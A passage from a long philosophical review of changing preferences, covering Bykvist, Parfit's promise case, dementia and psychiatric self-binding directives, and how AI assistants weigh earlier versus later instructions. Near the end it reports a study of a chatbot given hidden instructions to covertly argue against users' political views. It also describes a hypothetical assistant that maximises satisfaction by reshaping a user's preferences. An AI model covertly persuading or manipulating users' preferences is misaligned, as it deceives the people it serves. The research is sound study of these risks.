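| Alternate Thai and Italian | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 2,500 |
| Nine Thai and one Italian, then the reverse | 9 and 1 | 10 and 10 | 900 |
| Ten Thai, then ten Italian | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 |

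All three arrangements end with ten dinners of each kind, but the product is highest for the one that treats both friends well along the way. Klassen and colleagues mention that one could first combine each friend's results over time and then combine the two friends' totals. If we add up each friend's two counts before multiplying, the scores are 225, 209 and 200, so a bad start matters much less.

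The friends' tastes don't change in this example. Their selves at different times differ only in how well the assistant has served them, so the proposal would need an extra argument to cover people like Blandine. Multiplying her ratings gives the band 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 and physics 2 × 6 × 6 = 72, so physics wins. The band wins if we add the ratings with equal weights instead. The results differ because two of her three selves rate the band poorly, and low ratings reduce a product more than a sum.

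Adding ratings requires a common unit for different selves, because doubling the future self's ratings would make physics win the equally weighted sum. Doubling them wouldn't affect the order of the products, but multiplying requires a meaningful zero, because adding 10 to every rating would put the band ahead, with a product of 3,120 to 3,072 for physics. Multiplying also lets one zero veto an option: if Blandine's past self had rated physics at 0, its product would be 0 however much she loves it now. Such a zero is a reasonable warning about a friend who never gets the food they like, but it gives abandoned preferences far too much power.

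### Preferring the life you don't have

So far, Blandine's future preferences haven't depended on her choice. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. Marriage would give them higher standards, which their own marriage wouldn't meet. In Bykvist's later paper on the problem, one set of ratings with this pattern is:

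| | Rating of single life | Rating of married life |
|---|---|---|
| If they stay single | −2 | 0 |
| If they marry | 8 | 6 |

The person will prefer whichever life they don't have, so waiting to see which one they prefer won't help. Bykvist proposes comparing how they would feel about each life while leading it. They would rate single life at −2 if they were single and married life at 6 if they were married, so on this view marriage is better for them. The 8 they would give single life if married and the 0 they would give married life if single don't count, because those are attitudes to a life they wouldn't be leading.

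He reaches this view by way of an argument that preferences threaten to make judgments of well-being incoherent. Recall the woman who would rate single life at 0 and married life at −2 if she stayed single, and at 8 and 6 if she married. Two principles seem plausible:

- A life is good for someone if and only if they would favour it while leading it.
- If someone would prefer one of two lives whichever of them they led, that life is better for them.

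The principle about favouring implies that her married life is good for her and her single life isn't, while the principle about preferring implies that her single life is better for her. These can't both be true, because a life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is.

Bykvist gives up the principle about preferring, and two further examples support his choice. Suppose someone would rate both of two lives at −20 if they led the first, and both at 20 if they led the second. They would be indifferent between the lives whichever they led, yet they would be miserable in the first and love the second. The principle can also produce a cycle among three lives, A, B and C. Suppose that, from best to worst, someone who led A would rank the lives C, A, B; someone who led B would rank them A, B, C; and someone who led C would rank them B, C, A. The principle then implies that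 A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

Going by actual preferences isn't a good alternative. Consider the case of a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life they chose. If actual preferences decide, the better option is the one the philosopher will choose, so they would have to know what they were going to choose before they could work out what to choose.

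Bykvist agrees that regret matters, but he thinks a person's rating of their whole life already includes it. McKerlie's example of regret is someone who is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never having written the book that would have expressed their best ideas. A married person who would rather be single may feel regret too. If they rate married life at 6 and single life at 8, the 6 reflects how they feel about being married with that regret. Subtracting more because of the gap would count the regret twice. It could also make a life that someone loves count as bad because they can imagine a blissful one.

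In *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007), McKerlie accepts the broad conclusion that people should create the future self who will have more well-being. But he suggests in a note that Bykvist may be assuming that comparative preferences have no weight against how people feel about the life they lead. One could instead give them a little weight. Bykvist's stronger view seems right if people's ratings of their lives reflect everything they care about, but ordinary reports of satisfaction may leave out some regrets.

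His solution assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so it doesn't cover Blandine. In a 2022 paper he extended it to changes over time, arguing that how well off people are in a period depends only on their attitude to that period while they are living through it. Moreno replies that this confuses how well off people are at a time with how good a period is for them. In Moreno's view, the first depends on all the attitudes they have at that time, including attitudes to the past and future, while the second depends on all the attitudes they ever have to that period.

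The three measures give different results in Nagel's example of an adventurous youth and a quiet old age.

| | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Bykvist's measure | 10 | 7 |
| How well off the person is at the time | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
| How good the period is for the person | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |

Moreno thinks different decisions call for different measures. A friend who wants to comfort someone when that person is worst off should ask how well off the person is at each time. Someone deciding whether to add a period to a life should ask how good that period would be for the person living it. Both measures give the same total, 9, over the whole life.

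Bykvist objects to measuring each period of a person's life by adding up their attitudes to it at all times. In Bykvist's example, a young person rates youth at −2 and old age at −4, and later rates them at 2 and 4. Both periods total 0, though the person's life has clearly improved. Moreno can reply that the person is better off when old, because their ratings total −6 when young and 6 when old, even though neither period is better for them than the other. This reply is convincing if the young person cares how old age will go. If the −4 only expresses how they would feel about living that way now, it shouldn't be counted, and Bykvist's measure is the right one.

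### When someone can't imagine the outcome

All of these calculations require people to predict how they will rate a life. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this is sometimes impossible. People can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and some of these experiences also change what people value. Having a first child may do both. If it does, someone who isn't a parent can't predict how their future self would rate being one.

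Pettigrew's approach can use several predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who has talked to many parents might give themselves a 70% chance of rating parenthood at 8 and a 30% chance of rating it at −4, which gives an average of 4.4. Paul objects that choosing this way is inauthentic because it relies on statistics about others instead of people's own understanding of the life they are choosing. She suggests that they can choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Her objection seems too demanding as a general rule. People deciding whether to have an operation sensibly rely on other patients' reports, and ignoring parents' reports wouldn't make the decision to have a child more one's own.

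A choice isn't justified just because the person will be glad of it afterwards. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had them, but she would love a child conceived later just as much. Her future ratings of the two options are therefore equal, so her present preference for waiting should decide.

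Gladness is also based on the wrong comparison. Suppose pill A makes you rate lemon sorbet at 8 and chocolate ice cream at 9, while pill B makes you rate them at −9 and −8. You can have pill A followed by sorbet, or pill B followed by ice cream. If you choose pill B, you will be glad you got ice cream instead of sorbet. If you choose pill A, you will wish you had got ice cream, but you will enjoy your dessert far more than you would have with pill B.

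Approval afterwards can mislead outsiders in the same way. A nudge steers people towards an option without removing the others, and one test of a nudge is whether the people it affects approve of it. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's 2019 worry that people may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed their values. Odysseus's gratitude to his crew is better evidence, because he judges them by the values he had before he heard the Sirens.

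### Can losing a desire be an improvement?

If people could tell which changes in their desires were improvements, they would have a better reason to favour some selves over others. In *Desire's Own Reasons*, Tooming proposes that a desire is worth having, by the standards that apply to desires as such, if getting the thing would satisfy the person. Getting it isn't enough, since people often get what they wanted and feel disappointed. On this view, losing a desire whose fulfilment keeps disappointing you is an improvement.

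Tooming considers other tests less promising. You can't judge whether to want something by whether you will get it. Asking whether you want to have the desire only raises the same question about that further desire. Asking whether the thing is good in itself doesn't fit how desires work, because people can think something good without coming to want it. But people do adjust their desires in response to satisfaction and disappointment, and they can do this by imagining an outcome as well as by experiencing it. In studies Tooming cites, imagining the appealing aspects of a food strengthened people's cravings for it.

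If Blandine gave up music because playing in bands repeatedly left her unsatisfied, her change of mind is a kind of learning, and she has little reason to give her old desire much weight. If she would still find playing deeply satisfying, then by this test she has lost something worth wanting.

A cruel desire can pass the test if cruelty satisfies the person. Tooming accepts this because there may be stronger moral reasons against having that desire. The test is awkward to apply to a desire to be remembered after death, since the person won't be there to feel satisfied, although Tooming suggests that the satisfaction of people close to them might count instead. The test also relies on imagination, which Paul thinks fails for the most important choices. And when a choice changes what satisfies someone, both their earlier and later desires may pass.

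### Preferences about unfamiliar situations

Armstrong considers a related difficulty for AI systems that try to work out what people want. Suppose a well-off man says that if he were poor, he would put saving ahead of spending, but he would actually put spending first. His statement reveals a present preference about how to live in poverty, while the preference for spending is a hypothetical one that he would have if he became poor. If he also says he would ask his personal accountant for advice, one can ignore that, because poor people don't usually have personal accountants.

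Neither of the other two preferences is clearly the right one to follow. A plan that follows his present preference might force him to save when he is poor, and he would resent his former self for it. But he doesn't have the later preference now and may never have it. That preference could also depend on how he became poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment might leave him wanting different things. An AI system that could influence how he becomes poor could also influence which preference it would then have to satisfy.

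Armstrong wants a way of combining preferences that gives an acceptable result whichever of the two has priority. He suggests that it may be best to avoid situations where it is unclear whether someone's preferences apply. This seems like good advice when avoiding the situation requires giving up little, but telling Blandine to avoid every career that might change her would be much less helpful.

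### Is a person more than a series of selves?

Adding up the ratings of different selves ignores how the parts of a life fit together, which many people care about. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman argues that one can't in general infer the value of a life from the well-being it contains at each moment. A life that improves steadily can seem better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount. Later events can also affect the significance of earlier ones. If Blandine becomes a physicist, her years of practising may look like wasted effort or like part of finding out what she wanted.

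This is a problem for methods that score each period separately and then combine the scores. Pettigrew's formula handles it better, because each self rates a whole life and can rate a life that improves more highly. A different objection applies to his argument from gratitude. Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hope that Roshni would go to university, whereas Blandine herself gave up wanting to be a musician, and so seems to have released herself from any debt to that desire.

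Pettigrew answers that the comparison holds if we think of Blandine as a group of past and present selves, because each past self, like the grandmother, kept its values for as long as it existed. He points out that people who have changed a lot sometimes say "I was a different person then." In his view, Blandine can have existed all along and also have selves as members, just as a university can last for a century while its members come and go.

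But Blandine, unlike a university's new members, once held the views she later rejected. She knows from experience why she wanted to be a musician, and she may have weighed those reasons when she decided to stop. Pettigrew accepts a similar point about beliefs, which is why he lets the present self's probabilities stand for those of every self. He doesn't extend it to values because he thinks values aren't beliefs about what is objectively valuable, so new values needn't take account of whatever was right about the old ones.

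Changing one's mind for reasons is different from simply finding that a desire has gone, whether or not there are objective values. Someone who has reconsidered an earlier preference has already taken it into account, so counting it again seems to give it unfair weight against their present view. This supports giving little weight to past desires that people have knowingly rejected, although they may still feel grateful for the sacrifices they once made. It doesn't support ignoring future selves, who will have to live with the decision and whose preferences haven't yet been considered. The argument is also much weaker when illness has made someone unable to remember or weigh their earlier reasons.

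## Should an earlier instruction be enforced against a later wish?

People who give an old preference some weight can still set it aside, unless they have asked someone else to hold them to it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, so if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, asks her to revoke the document, and says that he releases her from the promise.

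### Whom does the wife wrong?

Most people think that someone who has received a promise can waive it, as long as they are of sound mind. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares this to military authority. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order, and then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. On this view, the wife wrongs nobody by consenting, but she wrongs her husband if she refuses, because he is sane and she is using a promise he has waived to keep him from his own property.

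Some promises survive an attempt to waive them. If you promise a friend never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg, their begging probably doesn't release you. Parfit explains this by saying that addiction clouds judgment, as the Sirens' song clouded Odysseus's. But the husband has simply stopped being a socialist, and nothing clouds his judgment.

Parfit suggests another reason why she might feel bound. He thinks that psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, are what matter in a person's identity over time. Once these connections have become weak, it can be natural to speak of an earlier self and a later self. The wife may believe that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that he no longer exists and so cannot release her from it. If so, she would betray the young man by consenting, whatever her husband now says. Parfit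 finds this belief plausible, though he doesn't argue that everyone in her position must share it.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this reasoning undermines itself. It relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can waive it. But Parfit also finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves, and the young man is giving away land that only his later self will inherit. If the two selves are different enough that the older man can't waive the promise, the younger man had no right to dispose of the older man's land.

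Beck also points out that the wife has aged too. If twenty years have given her husband a new self, they have probably given her one too, and her new self never promised anything. The more cautious answer is that both are still partly connected to their earlier selves, so she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her, and it is hard to say which is greater. Beck suggests that if the young man counts as dead, his wife has become his widow, so the document no longer gives her any power to consent.

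*How should we treat our future selves?* defends a right to an open present, the future self's claim to live by her own principles. If people have this right, the young man may wrong his older self by making the arrangement, and his wife helps him do so if she refuses the older man's request.

Sympathy for the peasants probably affects how people judge the case. Suppose instead that a young landowner expects to become a socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away. The promise has the same form, but it is much harder to believe that she should refuse when he later asks to do so. In the 1984 version of the story, but not the 1973 one, the nobleman calls his future self "corrupted", which implies that his earlier ideals were better. If they were, the wife may have a good reason to let the gift go ahead. But that reason comes from what the peasants deserve, and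 it would apply even if she had promised nothing.

### Dementia and the authority of a directive

The nobleman can still remember why he was a socialist and explain why he changed his mind, but someone with advanced dementia may be unable to do either. Many people write an advance directive, which gives instructions for their medical care in case they lose the ability to decide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal approach. Whoever decides for a patient should follow the directive if there is one. Otherwise they should work out what the patient would have chosen or, if they can't, do what is best for the patient. This approach suits permanently unconscious patients because they have no present wishes that could conflict with the directive, but patients with dementia often have such wishes.

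The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the case of Margo, who has advancing dementia but is sociable, clearly enjoys her life and expresses no wish to die. If she had signed a directive years ago refusing any treatment that would keep her alive in this state, Dworkin would follow it. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he observes that we can consider a person with dementia as they are now, or in light of their whole life, of which dementia is only the last stage. His arguments for following the directive take the second perspective.

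One of these arguments distinguishes two kinds of interest. People have experiential interests in enjoying themselves and avoiding boredom or pain. These end when the enjoyment does, so there is no point in giving a woman dolls because she loved them at six. People also have critical interests in the success of the things they value, whether or not they experience it. A sailor may care about preserving his wooden boat, and it makes sense to look after it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo's wish to avoid the indignity of dementia is a critical interest, so others can still satisfy it.

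The other argument is about authority. Dworkin thinks that people's most important interests are those they define for themselves while they are autonomous, meaning able to act on their own convictions and sense of who they are. Someone who has lost this ability can't define new interests to replace the old ones, so the old ones remain theirs. He applies this only to people whose loss is general, not to patients who merely can't follow a complicated medical decision.

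The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser opposed this kind of view in 1986. She argued that a decision made now can affect only the present and future, so it should serve the patient as they are now. She also argued that dementia may change someone so drastically that they are no longer the person who signed the directive. Dworkin rejects the second argument because he believes people remain the same person throughout dementia.

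Dresser's later objections don't depend on personal identity. In *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser argues that people face barriers to making an informed choice and are poor at predicting their quality of life with dementia. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten their deaths, but doesn't reject directives altogether. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser adds that families and professionals should reject options that would be painful or distressing for the patient.

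Other philosophers agree with Dworkin that the authority of a patient's current wishes depends on what the patient can still do, but disagree with him about which abilities are needed. Agnieszka Jaworska gives the example of a patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease who used to value independence above everything and didn't want to live with the disease. She no longer cares about independence but still values her family, although she is too confused to act on this without help. Jaworska thinks having values is enough, because other people can help the patient act on them. Seana Shiffrin thinks even less is needed.

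| | What lets a patient's present interests override the directive |
|---|---|
| Dworkin | being able to act on their own convictions |
| Jaworska | still valuing something, even if they need help to act on it |
| Shiffrin | being able to make choices and have preferences |

Dworkin seems right that a wish can still matter after someone has lost it. Margo never reconsidered and rejected her directive, so in Asker's terms she lost her wish involuntarily, like the woman who wanted her ashes scattered on a mountain. But scattering ashes can't hurt the woman who died, whereas following Margo's directive would end a life she is enjoying. Jaworska argues that survival matters more here than keeping a life story intact, because a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well. This seems convincing for someone as contented as Margo, but less so for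 a patient who is distressed most of the time, because following the directive would take much less from her.

The content of the directive also matters. Dresser distinguishes directives in which people refuse life-sustaining treatment, refuse feeding by mouth, or request life-ending drugs. Instructions to leave an infection untreated and to withhold food may be equally clear, but a carer who withholds food from a patient who wants to eat has to act against what the patient is asking for at that moment.

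### Psychiatric self-binding directives

A person with dementia is unlikely to recover enough to say whether following the directive was right. Bipolar disorder is different because episodes of mania or depression usually alternate with periods when the person is well. During an episode, people may refuse treatment they would accept at other times, spend money they can't afford to lose, or damage relationships that matter to them.

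In a self-binding directive, patients consent in advance to compulsory treatment that they expect to refuse when they are ill. Many people call it a Ulysses contract. It is a form of precommitment, but patients can still refuse treatment, so it relies on other people to overrule the refusal.

Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compare the law in the Netherlands, Germany, and England and Wales. Only the Netherlands had explicit provisions for these directives. Under Dutch law, a patient of at least sixteen writes the directive in consultation with the professional treating them. An independent physician first has to confirm that the patient has mental capacity, which roughly means the ability to make treatment decisions based on their own values. The directive must describe:

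- the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment
- the treatment the patient wants
- the longest time it may last
- the conditions for ending it early

When those circumstances arise, a court still has to authorise the treatment. Advance directives are binding in Germany, but doctors may treat people against their present wishes only if the ordinary legal criteria are met, so patients can't set their own. In England and Wales, patients can write a directive asking to be assessed and admitted when certain symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker must then agree that admission is necessary, and they can take the directive into account.

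In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed a 2017 survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder in the UK. Respondents were asked whether it was a good idea for a care plan to apply even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, and what their reasons were.

| | All respondents (932) | Those whose reasons the researchers analysed (565) |
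|---|---|---|
| In favour | 719 (77%) | 463 (82%) |
| Ambivalent | 120 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| Against | 90 (10%) | 65 (12%) |

The 77% is the better measure of support, because ambivalent people were much less likely to explain their answers. Even this figure may be too high, because only about 6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea.

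Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 wrote that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Many of them knew from experience what they were agreeing to, since 36% had been in compulsory detention, compared with 25% of opponents. Of the 65 opponents, 26 thought their views during an episode were valid, and 33 had practical concerns about writing or using a directive.

*Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) reports from the same survey that 88% of respondents wanted to plan their care in advance but 64% had not done so. Interest in self-binding was greater among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services. Trust is relevant because patients who sign such a directive give professionals power over them when they will be least able to object effectively.

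van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed people in the Netherlands with experience of legally enforceable directives: seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient said that the directive made early admission possible, because her episodes never reached the level of danger that the law otherwise required. Some participants reported that a directive could make compulsion unnecessary, either by reminding patients of what they had wanted or by reassuring them enough to continue treatment voluntarily.

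The directives raised many practical problems. The same patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to tell where that ended and illness began. Another patient's sister recognised a relapse that professionals had missed the day before. One woman's directive asked for medication as soon as she was admitted, but ward staff didn't hear about it for a week. Scholten and colleagues note that court authorisation can take more than four weeks, although a crisis can develop in days. Van Melle and colleagues support a procedure in which a trusted person and the psychiatrist apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

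Few Dutch patients have written self-binding directives, so the effects of enforcing them are hard to measure. Scholten and colleagues report that psychiatric advance directives in general significantly reduce involuntary admissions, but most of these don't authorise anyone to overrule a refusal. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) reports that compulsory care there hasn't declined since the law changed in 2020. That law covers much more than self-binding, so the trend provides little evidence about the directives themselves.

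Participants in the Dutch, German and British studies seldom worried that the person who signed the directive might be a different self from the one refusing treatment. Many of the Dutch participants had chosen to use these directives, so they were likely to favour them. Still, their experience suggests that the nobleman's problem needn't arise when someone becomes ill, recovers and can then judge what others did.

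### Which instruction should an AI assistant follow?

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says that a later instruction replaces an earlier one if they conflict and have the same level of authority. The levels, from highest to lowest, are rules that nobody can override, OpenAI's other rules, instructions from developers who build applications, instructions from users, and guidelines that context can override.

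The general's troops should follow the rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person. Suppose Leo, who is giving up smoking, tells an assistant in the morning to refuse if he asks it to order cigarettes that evening. In the evening he tells it to ignore this and place the order. Under this rule the assistant should place the order, even though Leo gave the first instruction so that it would refuse such a request.

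Leo could avoid this problem by giving the earlier instruction more authority. OpenAI notes that some developers use their own applications. If Leo builds a shopping assistant and puts the ban in its developer instructions, a request he makes as a user can't override it. He could still edit the application, but that takes more effort than sending another message.

Often a later message doesn't mention the earlier one. If it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells its models to assume that earlier context still matters when this is plausible, and to consider how much time has passed between messages. An instruction can also disappear without anyone replacing it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of the history, tending to keep the newest and most relevant material. Users may not know this has happened and may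 wrongly think an old instruction is still in force.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It asks Claude to balance several things when helping someone, including what the person immediately wants, the goals behind the request, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their long-term wellbeing. In the evening, Leo wants cigarettes, but his goal of giving up and his wellbeing count against ordering them. His right to decide is harder to apply, because he used it both when he set the rule and when he tried to cancel it.

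Askell and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks for a bug fix that Claude disagrees with. They want Claude to voice its concerns but still attempt the fix. By analogy, Claude might remind Leo of his plan and then place the order. That would usually be right if he had said only that he hoped to stop smoking, but it seems less adequate when he has asked the assistant not to accept a change of mind that evening. Askell and colleagues also recognise that firm rules can be useful when people would otherwise have a reason to manipulate the model. An assistant that reconsiders Leo's ban every evening gives him a reason to keep arguing with it.

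### Noticing that a preference is out of date

An assistant that remembers past conversations can mistakenly enforce a preference that its user has abandoned. Several recent tests examine this problem. *From Recall to Forgetting (2026)* points out that people update, correct and withdraw information over time, while most earlier memory tests mainly checked whether a system could retrieve something from a previous session. *Beyond Memory Construction (2026)* evaluates assistants on PersonaMem, a set of long conversation histories. One of its tasks is to track how a user's preference changes.

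In *MemSyco-Bench (2026)*, an evaluator sees a user's old preference, a newer one, the user's current question and the assistant's answer, and judges whether the assistant followed the newer preference. This test works well for a user who has changed diet. But if the user had asked the assistant to hold them to the old diet, the test would wrongly fail an assistant that did so.

Scoring can also hide a system's use of outdated information. *Fortunate Recall (2026)* presents a memory system that removes facts once they expire or are replaced. This removal lowered the system's score by 6.4 percentage points on questions about updated information in LongMemEval, an established test. The paper attributes the loss to the test's scoring, which accepts an answer containing the outdated fact if it also contains the new one. That explains why removing old facts brought no benefit, but it doesn't fully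 explain why the score fell, since an answer containing only the new fact should also pass. The system may sometimes have removed facts it still needed.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) bases its criteria for updated information on what the ideal answer should mention, so an answer that mentioned both the old and new facts might pass there too. This matters more when an assistant acts for someone than when it only answers questions. A reply can mention that Anna used to eat fish and is now vegetarian, but an assistant ordering her dinner has to choose one meal.

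The separate test in *Fortunate Recall* distinguishes several ways memory can go wrong, such as when a new preference replaces an old one, an event passes, a user retracts a statement, or an update changes only part of what the user said. In the same test, a system called FR-Bank scored 97% on recalling stable facts buried in long conversations. But a system can recall facts very well and still fail to notice when they no longer apply.

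### Wishes at the time of training and wishes now

"Do what people want" can mean doing what people wanted when developers trained the system, or what people want when it acts. Writers on alignment call the first static alignment and the second dynamic alignment. Suppose a town trains a system to run its parks as residents wish. The residents want short grass at the time, but ten years later they want meadows. A statically aligned system would keep mowing, while a dynamically aligned one would stop.

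Static alignment makes a system more predictable and may protect it from malicious attempts to change its goals. But it lets the people who were around during training bind later generations, who never agreed to this, much as the young nobleman wanted to bind his older self. It can also preserve mistakes. Askell and colleagues expect parts of Anthropic's constitution to look misguided later, and want people to be able to correct the models trained on it.

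Dynamic alignment is therefore the better starting point for most long-lived systems, but it doesn't settle what to do about Leo. At nine in the evening he wants a cigarette, but if asked, he might say that he still wants to quit. A system that follows current wishes has to decide which of these to follow. The two kinds of alignment can also occur together. OpenAI trains its models to let later instructions replace earlier ones, and this rule can stay the same for years while the wishes users express change every day.

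### What makes enforcement reasonable?

Four differences between these cases help to decide when an earlier instruction should win.

| | Can the person weigh the matter later? | Did they know what the change would be like? | Can anyone undo the result? | Is there an agreed way to revoke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobleman's promise | yes | only by guessing | not once the peasants own the land | no, because the promise removed it |
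| Margo's directive | no | no | no | only if she provided one |
| Directive for mania | often not | yes, after earlier episodes | partly | yes, when the person is well |
| Leo's evening ban | less well than usual | yes | yes | only if he sets one up |

Competence matters most, because people who understand the issue and can weigh their reasons should normally be able to change their minds. Predicting the change isn't enough to justify enforcing the earlier instruction. The nobleman foresaw that he would lose his ideals, but this gave his wife no reason to think his later judgment would be worse. People who have been through several manic episodes know more than he did, because they have seen how they think when ill and have judged those decisions again after recovering.

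When competence is in doubt, a good guide is to prefer the option that can be reversed. If the wife lets her husband keep his land, he can still give it away later, but if she refuses, he can't take it back from the peasants. Similarly, a doctor who treats Margo's infection can reconsider the directive the next time she falls ill, but not if she dies. Reversibility doesn't always favour the present wish. A short stay in hospital may be easier to recover from than a manic episode in which someone loses their home. Even a reversible measure can do harm, since the memory of compulsory treatment can be traumatic.

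An agreed way to revoke an instruction can protect it from a passing impulse without making it permanent. The nobleman's original document did this reasonably well, because his wife could have asked him to explain his change of mind and consented if she thought it was sincere. Her promise removed that safeguard. The Dutch requirement to set a maximum duration is another safeguard, because it limits how long a mistaken directive can authorise treatment.

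An assistant enforcing an instruction would also need a trigger it can check. Psychiatrists who meet their patients in person find it hard to judge whether someone has lost capacity, and an assistant reading a few messages is likely to find it harder. It would be safer for Leo to specify a time of day than to ask the assistant to decide whether he is thinking clearly. The assistant should also confirm that the ban was his idea. Scholten and colleagues warn that relatives and professionals can put undue pressure on patients writing directives, and a partner or employer could put similar pressure on someone choosing an assistant's settings.

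Leo might therefore tell the assistant not to order cigarettes after six in the evening for the next month. He might also tell it to accept a cancellation only before noon, and to apply it from the following day. The assistant would have to store these instructions as a setting that an ordinary message can't replace, and show him that it is still active. If he asks for cigarettes at nine on Tuesday evening, the assistant should refuse and remind him how to cancel. If he writes on Wednesday morning that he has decided to keep smoking, it should lift the ban from Thursday, even if it thinks he is making a mistake.

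## What should an AI system do when its actions change what people want?

Leo changed his own mind about cigarettes. An assistant that talks to someone every day could also change what that person wants, perhaps without anyone intending it. How much this matters depends partly on how easily people's preferences change.

### How stable are people's preferences?

Some preferences change without any outside influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices, and the same six pairs came up twice in every session, in a shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covered 404 people who completed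 three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues then trained simple models to predict each person's choices. They divided people at the median by how consistent their repeated answers were, and again by how much their overall pattern of choices changed between sessions. Depending on the model, error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. A better model could remove only some of these errors, because a model that always gives the same answer to a question will sometimes be wrong about a person whose answer changes.

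The choices don't reveal why people changed. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. The study covered only days, and its participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients, so it can't show how much considered moral views change over years.

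In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested deliberate influence with a chatbot they built. They recruited 3,160 registered American voters, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

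The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have changed about 1% and 21% of votes, respectively. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because people whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics gave it few, and their views moved no further.

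This is fairly reassuring about a company that quietly adds an instruction to its chatbot, especially since users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. It is less reassuring about a system that learns from its users' reactions, because it could discover effective tactics by trial and error. Velez and colleagues point out that they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas further training can make a model more persuasive.

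Other experiments suggest that conversations can change more than people's views on a policy. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot could make people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient, and that the changes persisted. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's values shifted temporarily towards personal concerns after they interacted with language models. Together, these experiments suggest that people's preferences can change considerably when a conversation is about the subject, and much less when a chatbot slips in an occasional remark.

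### A reward function that the system can alter

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. So far, her case is like Leo's. But suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It reassures her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would be horrified.

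Most alignment methods assume that a person has a fixed reward function, which scores what the system does. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in steps, in which each action earns a reward and changes the state of the world. In their version, an action can also change the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes whatever affects their ratings, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

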